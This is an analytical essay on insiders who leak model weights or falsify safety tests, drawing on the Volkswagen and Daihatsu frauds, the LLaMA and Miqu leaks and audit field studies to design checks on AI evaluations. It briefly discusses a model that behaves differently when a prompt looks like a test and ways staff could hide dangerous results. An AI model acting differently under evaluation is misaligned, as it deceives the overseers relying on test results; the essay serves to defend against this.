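An outsider can recruit two insiders separately, so neither has to approach the other. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting for Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, had managed the company's relations with public figures in the Middle East. The jury heard that a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, that he received at least $200,000, and that he looked up the personal details of critics of the Saudi government. It convicted him in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld his convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing, and the Supreme Court later agreed to review one of the convictions.

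Prosecutors accuse the other employee, an engineer, of accessing the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. According to the *New York Times*, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that the Saudis were cultivating him. The company questioned him that December and put him on leave. He left for Saudi Arabia the next day and has not stood trial.

A foreign official can look for accomplices at less risk than a thief inside the company. An employee who refuses can alert the company, but the company can't dismiss or arrest the official, who can send somebody else. If a transfer requires two people's approval and the official recruits both, he can coordinate them without either learning who the other is, so neither could expose the other in return for leniency.

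The Twitter case shows that a government was willing to cultivate more than one employee of the same company at about the same time. It is not an example of insiders combining their approvals, because access to Twitter's data did not require two.

### Weights that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and shared the weights with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta has never publicly identified the source. The company kept sharing the models with approved researchers, and in July it released a successor for almost anyone to download.

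Vetting becomes less effective as more people receive the weights. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 1,000 people and is 99.9 per cent sure that each one will not leak them. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The chance is almost the same with 50 employees if the developer is 98 per cent sure of each.

The second leak came through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that it resembled the models of the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from. A watermark may discourage a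 customer's staff from leaking a model, but the developer can't use it to get a leaked file back.

Neither leak required collusion. A two-person rule inside Meta or Mistral would not have prevented them, because both companies had deliberately shared the weights. The leaks are evidence of how partners and customers who hold copies might act, but little evidence of what a developer's own engineers would do.

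### The cases compared

| Case | People and their ties | Material | How it came to light | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ding | One engineer, an intern who scanned his badge, and a business partner in China | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and data-centre software | Google noticed later uploads, then learned of his company | Theft convictions; sentence of one day under 12 months; both sides appealing |
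| Google and other firms (alleged) | Two sisters and the husband of one | Hundreds of files and photographs on processors | Google's monitoring | Indictment in February 2026; no reported verdict |
| OpenAI (alleged) | One engineer | Conversations in a meeting room | Sweep for recording devices | Criminal charge in October 2026 |
| TSMC (alleged) | A former engineer and two old colleagues | Details of the 2-nanometre process | TSMC's monitoring | Indictment in August 2025 |
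| Samsung and CXMT | Former Samsung staff and a new employer | Memory-chip processes | Criminal investigation in South Korea | Seven-year sentence in February 2025; ten people indicted in December 2025 |
| Twitter | Two employees with links to Saudi officials | Users' personal data | Reported warning from Western intelligence | One conviction in 2022; the other employee is abroad |
| Meta, LLaMA | Unknown | Model weights | Public link | No known prosecution |
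| Mistral | A customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Public upload | No known prosecution |

In three of the cases, an employer questioned a suspect or cut off their access before it knew the full extent of the problem. Ding then made another copy and booked a flight, the elder sister allegedly began photographing screens, and the Twitter engineer left the country. Ding's signed statement was false and the sister's allegedly was too, so such statements are poor evidence that no copies remain. When a company finds a small unauthorised transfer, it should search the employee's full history before accepting an explanation. In Ding's case, checking the entrance footage would also have revealed a helper.

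In the accounts of these cases, no accomplice came forward. Monitoring or a security sweep raised the first alarm at Google, TSMC and OpenAI, whereas tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in the ACFE survey. Perhaps colleagues are less likely to notice someone copying files than someone living beyond their salary. Technology companies also log more of what their staff do. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Google may have learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing from a tip. The indictment doesn't include how the company found out.

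### What the cases can show about stolen weights

Nobody in these cases is known to have needed a second person's approval to obtain the material. Ding could read the files he took, and each sister allegedly used her own access. Their accomplices provided an alibi, a place to keep copies or access at another company. The cases therefore can't show how often two insiders would agree to defeat a two-person rule, or how often such a rule deters people from trying.

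These thefts also involve much less data than a theft of weights. If each of the 2,000 pages in Ding's case took up a megabyte, he uploaded two gigabytes over almost a year. A one-terabyte model is 500 times larger. A monitoring system that missed his uploads might well detect a transfer of that size, although a patient thief could also take weights gradually. The Ding case is better evidence about the theft of designs and training methods, which can be valuable in small amounts.

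Prosecutions don't cover groups that were never caught or breaches that companies handle internally. Geo News reports that in October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Such a statement isn't tested as it would be at a trial, and outsiders can't tell from it whether employees stole secrets, reported a danger or broke a rule by accident.

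The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that the risk is low, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a publicly known theft of weights by a group of insiders. If every such theft became public, a yearly risk above about 14 per cent per developer would be hard to reconcile with that record, because the chance of seeing no thefts in those 20 developer-years would be less than 5 per cent. If only half became public, the limit would rise to about 28 per cent. If only one in ten did, the record would be consistent with any level of risk, even a theft at every developer every year.

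## Records of falsified safety tests, in industry and in AI

Linwei Ding copied Google's files for almost a year before anyone noticed, but staff at some carmakers have falsified tests for much longer. From 2006 to 2015, Volkswagen staff deceived American regulators about diesel pollution, and staff at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu falsified certification tests between 1989 and 2023. Volkswagen's managers knew and overruled the engineers who objected, while investigators found almost no sign that Daihatsu's managers knew.

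### Volkswagen's diesel emissions

To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. The company tests the car on rollers at a published sequence of speeds to get it. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. According to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which Volkswagen admitted the fraud, supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want. Their engineers wrote software that detected the published test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

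The engineers took the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function existed only to beat the test and could not be used in the American project. That autumn, junior engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a November meeting, the department head decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007, under a new head, ended with the same decision.

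The objectors complained internally, as most companies ask worried staff to do, but only to people who wanted the engine. Once overruled, they could obey, resign or report their employer to a regulator. The plea agreement does not describe anyone going to a regulator before 2015.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. To keep the secret, they had to explain this to two more supervisors, one of them responsible for quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Some staff raised concerns again when colleagues proposed using the position of the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably. A supervisor approved the change in 2013, and Volkswagen later installed it in existing cars as a supposed improvement.

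Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer regulators' questions. For more than a year they blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that did not address the real cause.

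California's regulators asked increasingly detailed questions and ran their own tests, and they and the federal agency threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at a meeting the next day. An employee disobeyed and told the Californians at the meeting that some cars treated emissions differently during tests. On 3 September, the company formally admitted using the device.

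Getting from a clear discrepancy to an explanation therefore took 17 months, even with a regulator that could block sales. An AI evaluator whose result differs from the developer's could face the same delay, because the developer can offer many innocent explanations. Test records would shorten the dispute, if they survive. At Volkswagen and Audi, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents after hearing that a lawyer for the company had recommended it. Volkswagen recovered many of them, but an AI developer would do better to store test records where the people who ran the tests can't delete them.

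The length of the deception also bears on Grimes's formula for how long secrets last. If 40 people knew during the eight years before the road tests, and each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the fraud in any year, the secret would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving. For an even chance of survival, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.2 per cent per person. Some of the 40 probably learned of the fraud late, and one notorious case can't establish an average rate of exposure. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a secret shared by dozens of employees will soon come out by itself.

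### The convictions at Volkswagen

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. An engineer who had helped design the engine also pleaded guilty. IAV, an engineering firm that worked on the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million. IAV's part in the fraud is a reason not to treat a contractor as an independent check on a company it depends on for work.

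On 26 May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial that lasted almost four years. The German news report *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025) gives their sentences, and Claims Journal (2025) describes the judge's reasons.

| Former position | Sentence | Judge's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Head of diesel engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison | Led the work from 2007 and could easily have stopped the fraud |
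| Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison | Took part in the key decision in 2006; cooperated to some extent |
| Department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended | Cooperated early; first to admit the device to American authorities |
| Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended | Learned of the fraud only in 2013 |

The most senior of the four received the shortest sentence, because the court judged each man by what he knew and when. Someone investigating a falsified AI evaluation would have to establish the same facts about each person involved, which is difficult if no one keeps dated records of decisions. The court also gave the department head a lighter sentence for cooperating early, but he came forward after the road tests, so his case is weak evidence about whether leniency could have ended the fraud sooner.

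*Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that the verdicts are not final because appeals are pending, and that the last of the Braunschweig trials has opened against six other former employees, with hearings planned until December 2028. Prosecutors in an earlier trial alleged that the accused wanted both to maximise the company's profits and to benefit themselves through their pay and bonuses, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The defendants in these trials are presumed innocent. Audi's former chief executive received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months in a separate trial, and that sentence is final.

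How far up the company knowledge of the fraud went is still disputed. The supervisors in the American plea agreement all ranked below Volkswagen's management board, and the agreed facts draw heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen itself commissioned from the law firm Jones Day, as the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* points out. Volkswagen's former chief executive denies responsibility, and the court has suspended his case because of his health. Nearly ten years after the fraud came out, some witnesses were apparently still protecting themselves or one another. The Braunschweig judge accused them of deliberately giving false or vague testimony, and prosecutors have opened more than 30 cases over it.

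### Daihatsu's vehicle certification

Daihatsu is a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, some of which Toyota sells under its own name. In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted that staff had rigged side-impact tests. They had cut notches into the back of the plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, but the cars on sale did not have these notches.

Daihatsu then appointed an independent committee, chaired by a former judge. The committee's summary report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山, 2023), lists 174 irregularities. The oldest dated from 1989, and they became more numerous from 2014 onward. Staff had put false information in the certification documents in 143 cases, improperly altered a car or its test equipment in 28, and manipulated the original data in three. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023)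 reports that the irregularities affected 64 models and three engines, in 25 categories of test. Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was producing.

Some of the false entries seem almost pointless. In tests of how cars injure pedestrians, staff recorded a lower impact speed to avoid having to explain why the real one exceeded the permitted range. A test at higher speed is harder to pass, so the car might well have qualified anyway. In another case, staff tested only the passenger's headrest and reported the result as the driver's, because they had no time for another test and thought the two seats would perform alike.

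Other irregularities were more serious. On some models, a timer set off the airbags during the test because the control unit that was supposed to detect the crash wasn't ready. After an official crash test in 1998, staff replaced some of the data with rehearsal data they had prepared in advance, then gave it to the government inspector. The inspector attended the test but relied on the company's measuring system for the numbers. An outside evaluator who watches an AI developer run a test has the same problem unless the evaluator also controls the logs.

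### Schedules and silence at Daihatsu

The committee traced the irregularities mainly to Daihatsu's pride in developing cars quickly. Schedules assumed that every step would go well. Designers often took longer than planned, engineers had to fix problems, and certification came last, so the delays left testers with less time. Crash tests destroy cars, and to save money the company limited how many the testers could use. They often had only one chance to pass, while colleagues elsewhere in the company took passing for granted and considered changing the launch date unthinkable. Toyota said it regretted that the growing number of models it had taken from Daihatsu since 2013 might have added to the burden.

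Staff kept quiet partly because managers knew little about certification and the testers didn't believe that telling them would solve anything. People who made mistakes could also expect harsh criticism. Some staff understood the rules poorly, or told themselves that a car was safe if it had passed a harder test in development and that only the paperwork was wrong.

Daihatsu had an internal reporting system, which employees used 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023. The committee found no report that pointed to the falsified tests, apart from some suggestions about underlying causes. For about 60 per cent of the cases it pursued in 2022, the company asked the department where the problem had arisen to investigate. It also didn't tell anonymous reporters the outcome, even when it could contact them. The fraud came to light after somebody went to an outside organisation. An AI developer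 can't assume that staff trust its hotline with the most serious problems just because they use it often.

The committee found evidence against group leaders, who were junior supervisors, and in a few cases a section head. It found no evidence that more senior managers had ordered or knowingly allowed the falsifications. It described those involved as ordinary employees under extreme pressure, and mainly blamed the executives who had pushed for speed without considering that staff might cheat. The committee interviewed 147 people, examined the electronic data of 37 and received survey answers from 3,642 of 3,696 staff. The finding about senior managers is more persuasive than a few denials would be, especially since the committee was willing to blame executives, but it isn't proof, because managers had an obvious reason to deny knowing.

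*ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, covers 142 irregularities in Japanese certification. Daihatsu's checks found that in 141 of these the cars met the standards or the stated figures were valid, and that the remaining one might not comply. Retesting the cars would therefore have been a poor way to detect the irregularities, since nearly all the results would have seemed in order.

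Comparing documents would have worked much better. Since 2013 the same department had carried out many of the crash tests, written up the results and prepared the certificates, and nobody else compared the certificates with the test reports. Staff had written the request for timer-fired airbags on a test form, so the files contained evidence of that irregularity. At Volkswagen the documents could match the laboratory results because the car had passed in the laboratory, and only a test under different conditions revealed the fraud. An auditor of AI evaluations therefore needs both to compare documents and to test under different conditions.

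The committee recommended separating development, testing and certification, and giving each its own reporting line and workplace to make the separation effective. In January 2024, the ministry ordered Daihatsu to reform its whole system and report on its progress every quarter.

### The stages of an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation also goes through several people before it becomes a published claim. The table lists the people likely to be involved, but companies divide the work differently.

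| Stage | Who is responsible | Who would have to agree to a false result | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model version | Training or release team | One person, if the testers can't identify the version; otherwise the testers too | A comparison of the tested and released files |
| Planning the test | Head of the evaluation team | One person, if nobody reviews the plan | A dated plan, or a repeat by a team that tries harder |
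| Running the test | Evaluation engineers | One engineer, if nobody else sees the logs | Automatic logs of every attempt |
| Grading the answers | Human graders, or whoever manages the grading software | One grader, or both if two grade separately | A second grading of the stored answers |
| Comparing the score with a threshold | Safety managers or a committee | Several people, unless they see only a summary | The threshold as written before the test |
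| Publishing the report | Writers, lawyers and executives | Anyone who has read both the internal and public versions | A comparison of the two versions |

At the first stage, the company might test one version of a model and release another. A hash is a short code calculated from a model's files, and any change to the files will almost certainly change the hash. If the testers record it and somebody outside the release team checks it at launch, a substitution is easy to spot. The testers also need to record the instructions, filters and tools they used with the model, because these affect its behaviour without altering the weights. Developers often have good reasons to update a model after testing, so a mismatch should lead to questions and perhaps a new test before any accusation.

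Volkswagen's tested and sold cars ran the same software, so comparing hashes would not have caught the fraud. The AI equivalent is a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, either because somebody planted a trigger or because training happened to produce that behaviour. Evaluators can look for this by giving the model tasks that resemble ordinary use and comparing the results with records of its behaviour after release, although a difference would not show that anybody had intended it.

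The testing plan is harder to audit because a weak test may look like an ordinary budget decision. An auditor can compare the time, computing power and expert help that a team gave to testing successive models. If one model received 500 hours of testing and its successor received 50, the team should be able to explain why. The auditor also needs to know whether the plan changed after the first results came in.

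Complete logs matter because accurate data can support very different claims. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts. It will probably fail a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10). A report that the model "failed the task" therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts. If the logging system numbers every attempt automatically, a missing attempt leaves a gap in the sequence, so one engineer can't discard the successes unnoticed.

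Grading takes relatively little work to check. Suppose a grader has wrongly marked ten of 200 answers as failures. An auditor who regrades 30 answers chosen at random has about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and about a 97 per cent chance with 60 answers. The auditor shouldn't see the original marks before regrading. Some answers are hard to judge, so a few disagreements are normal, but honest errors should not all make the model look safer.

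Comparing results with a threshold usually involves more people, but this offers little protection if they all rely on one summary. The official process for Daihatsu's certificates accepted what was on them. A committee member should be able to open the test records and choose which answers to read. The minutes should record the threshold set before the test, who proposed any exception and who objected. If the committee changed a threshold for a sound reason, the minutes would also protect its members from a false accusation.

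Evaluators can most easily notice a problem when the report is published, because they can compare its claims with what they remember. Any written statement a developer asks them for should therefore cover the published report as well as the test itself.

Repeat tests can check several stages at once, but they need enough tasks. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 20 per cent of its tasks, and an auditor using a similar but separate set gets 35 per cent. With 200 tasks in each set, chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 15. With 30 tasks in each, the typical difference is about 11 points, so chance could explain the gap. Even the larger test can't show whether the developer committed fraud or the auditor was better at drawing out the model's abilities.

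### The dispute over Llama 4

A 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models concerned the first of these stages. In April, Meta released two models in the family and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that the public could download. Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the version was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked far lower.

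More seriously, an anonymous online post alleged that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions. Meta's head of generative AI denied this and attributed the mixed quality that users reported to early problems in how different services ran the models.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in the people involved.

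LeCun's remarks deserve weight because he held a senior post at Meta, but he didn't run the team that built Llama 4, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction. An interview also doesn't establish who chose each version or what they told one another. If his account is right, several people may have known that the comparison was misleading, but that wouldn't prove a secret agreement, particularly since Meta had disclosed part of what it did.

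The dispute over Llama 4 also concerned how good the models were, not how dangerous. People voted for answers they liked, and a high score helped Meta promote the model. In a safety evaluation, a developer that wanted to launch would usually be tempted to make a model look less capable of harm. Llama 4 should not be counted as a case of staff jointly falsifying a safety evaluation. It does show that versions sharing one model name can get very different results, and that outsiders can discover this quickly when they have access to the released version. When a developer keeps the weights private, evaluators can't make this comparison unless the developer gives them access.

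### Secret agreements and open pressure

A team can produce a false result without any secret agreement if everyone feels the same pressure. Suppose six people review an evaluation, and each normally has a 30 per cent chance of objecting to a misleading result. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is about 88 per cent. If a fixed launch date cuts each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one objects falls to about 26 per cent, and the company loses most of the protection it expected from having six reviewers.

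Leniency would do little for such a team, because it works by making accomplices afraid of one another, and these reviewers have no secret agreement to reveal. They may not think they have done anything wrong. Changing the schedule would help more, as would giving one person the authority to delay a launch without having to persuade the product team. Extra time would not stop people who have secretly agreed to cheat, and it could help them prepare a better story. To catch them, a developer would need independent records, surprise checks and outside audits.

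Investigators also need to search for more than coded messages and missing files. Volkswagen's staff deleted files and rehearsed a false explanation, which helped to show that they knew what they were hiding. But people who falsify tests under open pressure may leave the evidence in ordinary documents, as Daihatsu's testers did with the form that requested a timer.

Pressure from managers and conspiracy can occur together. Volkswagen's engineers discussed the defeat device in meetings, and some argued openly against it, but they and their supervisors kept it from regulators and customers. An employee in the engine department would have felt pressure from a manager's decision, even though regulators saw the same conduct as a conspiracy. An evaluation team at an AI developer could be in the same position if a senior executive tells it in a meeting that the model has to pass.

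Executives can learn that staff are under pressure before they learn of any fraud. Around 2019 and 2020, after several mistakes in certification documents, Daihatsu staff told a meeting attended by top management that they needed a longer development schedule to keep the test cars identical to those on sale, and the company added two weeks.

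## Outside auditors and staff who report: field studies and rules for AI

Road tests by outside researchers exposed fraud at Volkswagen, and a report to an outside organisation exposed fraud at Daihatsu. An AI developer can make similar fraud easier to expose by letting outside auditors check its evaluations and making it safe for staff to report misconduct. Field studies of factories and large companies suggest that neither audits nor staff reporting work well when the company under suspicion controls the auditor's income or the employee's career.

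### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* takes this as a sign that many auditors skipped some of the tests.

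Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Of the 473 factories due for audits in two industrial regions, they chose about half at random for the new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of real measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

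Late in the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
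| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, although auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

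A regulator could also look for falsification without repeating any test, by collecting evaluation results from several AI developers and checking whether too many fall just below the score that would trigger extra safeguards, as the pollution readings did with the limit. There are far fewer AI evaluations than pollution readings, so the pattern would have to be very strong to stand out.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of that. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one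 and a half times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. Similarly, an honest report that an AI model is dangerous will change little unless somebody with power over the launch acts on it.

### Why the trial tested a package

Duflo and colleagues didn't test the parts of the new system separately, so they can't say how much each contributed. They had too few factories to do so, and they expected some parts to fail alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the factory, if nobody checked their work. Checks would be less effective if factories could still look for a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low couldn't afford to take the measurements. An AI developer that only pays its auditors more therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that its audits are honest.

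The evidence about the accuracy payments is weaker. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the payments began. The payments were not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused the rise.

The best and worst fees differed by only 17,500 rupees, or about $350 at the exchange rate Duflo and colleagues use, and a factory that risked losing its electricity could surely have offered more. Under economic models of bribed supervisors, the auditor should then have taken the bribe. Perhaps factories found it hard to bribe a stranger, or auditors feared losing their certificates. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

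A fifth may be too low a checking rate for AI. If each factory has a 20 per cent chance of a visit from checkers, an auditor with ten factories has an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor who completes only two AI evaluations a year would have a 36 per cent chance. To raise that to 89 per cent, checkers would have to repeat about two-thirds of all evaluations. Repeating whole tests would be expensive, but regrading stored answers would be much cheaper.

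Random assignment is also less effective in a small industry. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. If only four organisations can audit five AI developers, each auditor and developer will know that they will soon be paired again.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They found the cases through shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles on each. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the frauds remain allegations. These cases resemble falsified safety evaluations more closely than the ACFE's do, because they concern what managers did in the company's name.

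In 64 of the cases the company disclosed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14 per cent, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues attribute the success of employees and industry regulators partly to what they learn in their ordinary work. Outsiders can learn much less about an AI model that a company hasn't released, so employees might expose a larger share of cases involving such models.

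Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. In most cases the client ended the relationship. The comparison rests on about 16 auditors, but the difference is large. Suppose an AI audit contract is worth $2 million a year, and reporting a falsified evaluation raises the chance of losing it from 15 to 50 per cent. Reporting would then cost the auditor an average of $700,000 in the first year alone.

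After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire and dismiss a company's auditor. The share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light then rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The change in who hires auditors may not explain the rise, because other reforms took effect at about the same time and auditors had just seen the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapse.

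The same act protected employees who reported fraud from dismissal, but their share fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job does little to help someone whose colleagues shun them or whose employer goes bankrupt. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all employees who reported fraud had hidden their identity.

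### Rewards for reporting

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues studied the effect of these rewards by comparing healthcare, where the government pays for so much of the care, with other industries. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had, but healthcare could still differ in some way they didn't measure.

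Critics object that large rewards will tempt people to make false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for signs of this in shareholder lawsuits and found that the share dismissed or settled for less than $3 million was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. This is reassuring but indirect, since shareholders and their lawyers brought those suits, and an employee's false report might never lead to one. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) review the debate in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* and conclude that many published claims about such rewards have no empirical support or contradict the independent research.

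The SEC also pays for tips about financial fraud. According to JD Supra's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting*, the SEC has received more than 42,000 tips since the 2021 financial year and has barred five people under its rule against false and frivolous filings. A law firm that represents whistleblowers wrote the article, so it has a stake in the matter. Only extreme cases lead to a ban, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how many tips were mistaken or useless. The SEC made just over 260 awards in the same period, about one for every 160 tips, so its staff have to read many tips that don't lead to an award, even if very few are lies.

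When staff report falsified AI evaluations, honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lies. An evaluator may mistake a colleague's quality control for fraud, so an agency could pay for a report only after confirming the claim from the test records.

Funding the rewards is a harder problem. In the settled cases Dyck and colleagues describe, whistleblowers received between $35 million and $70 million because the government had recovered far larger sums. A false safety result may not cost the government anything. If the reward were a share of a $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one breach of its AI law, it would be between $150,000 and $300,000. That might not persuade an engineer to report if their shares in the company are worth several million dollars.

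### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

AI developers today usually set the terms of their own audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that each developer negotiates its own contracts, rarely publishes them, and can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone reads the result. Gujarat's factories at least had to choose from certified auditors and file the results with a regulator.

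Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of a company's safety and security as a whole, including its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and work on standard terms that make it harder for the company to pick an auditor likely to give a favourable verdict. People would have to wait before moving between an AI developer and an auditor. A non-profit body with government backing would "audit the auditors" and could withdraw their accreditation, much like the checks on auditors in Gujarat.

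The proposal is less definite about how to pay auditors. It calls for urgent research into payment methods that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but no such method is part of the working system yet. Several contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could gain from more demand for audits.

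A central pool would be fairly simple to set up for AI. Every large developer could pay into a fund according to its revenue, and a public body could use the money to appoint auditors at a fixed fee. Developers could no longer replace an auditor for reporting bad news, but they could still object to one who worked for a competitor. The law would need to make participation compulsory, because developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave a voluntary fund. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30 per cent of eligible factories did not file one in a typical year.

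### What an auditor can see

Falsified records can still mislead an independent auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors would get more confidential information and a wider view of the organisation.

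Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Until they are, even a good audit can miss a falsified evaluation if several insiders give the same false account and control the evidence. It would be more likely to catch someone who falsified results carelessly, or a company that had let its testing deteriorate.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access, in proportion to the audit, to training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Each makes a false story harder to maintain. The auditor can compare the testing that a team claims to have done with the computing records, which another department keeps, and can question the engineers separately. Anyone falsifying results would then also have to alter the other department's records or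 recruit somebody there.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is present every day could watch tests as they happen and hear about disagreements before anyone edits the minutes. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, visited each factory for only about a day in each of three seasons, and the factory knew the date in advance.

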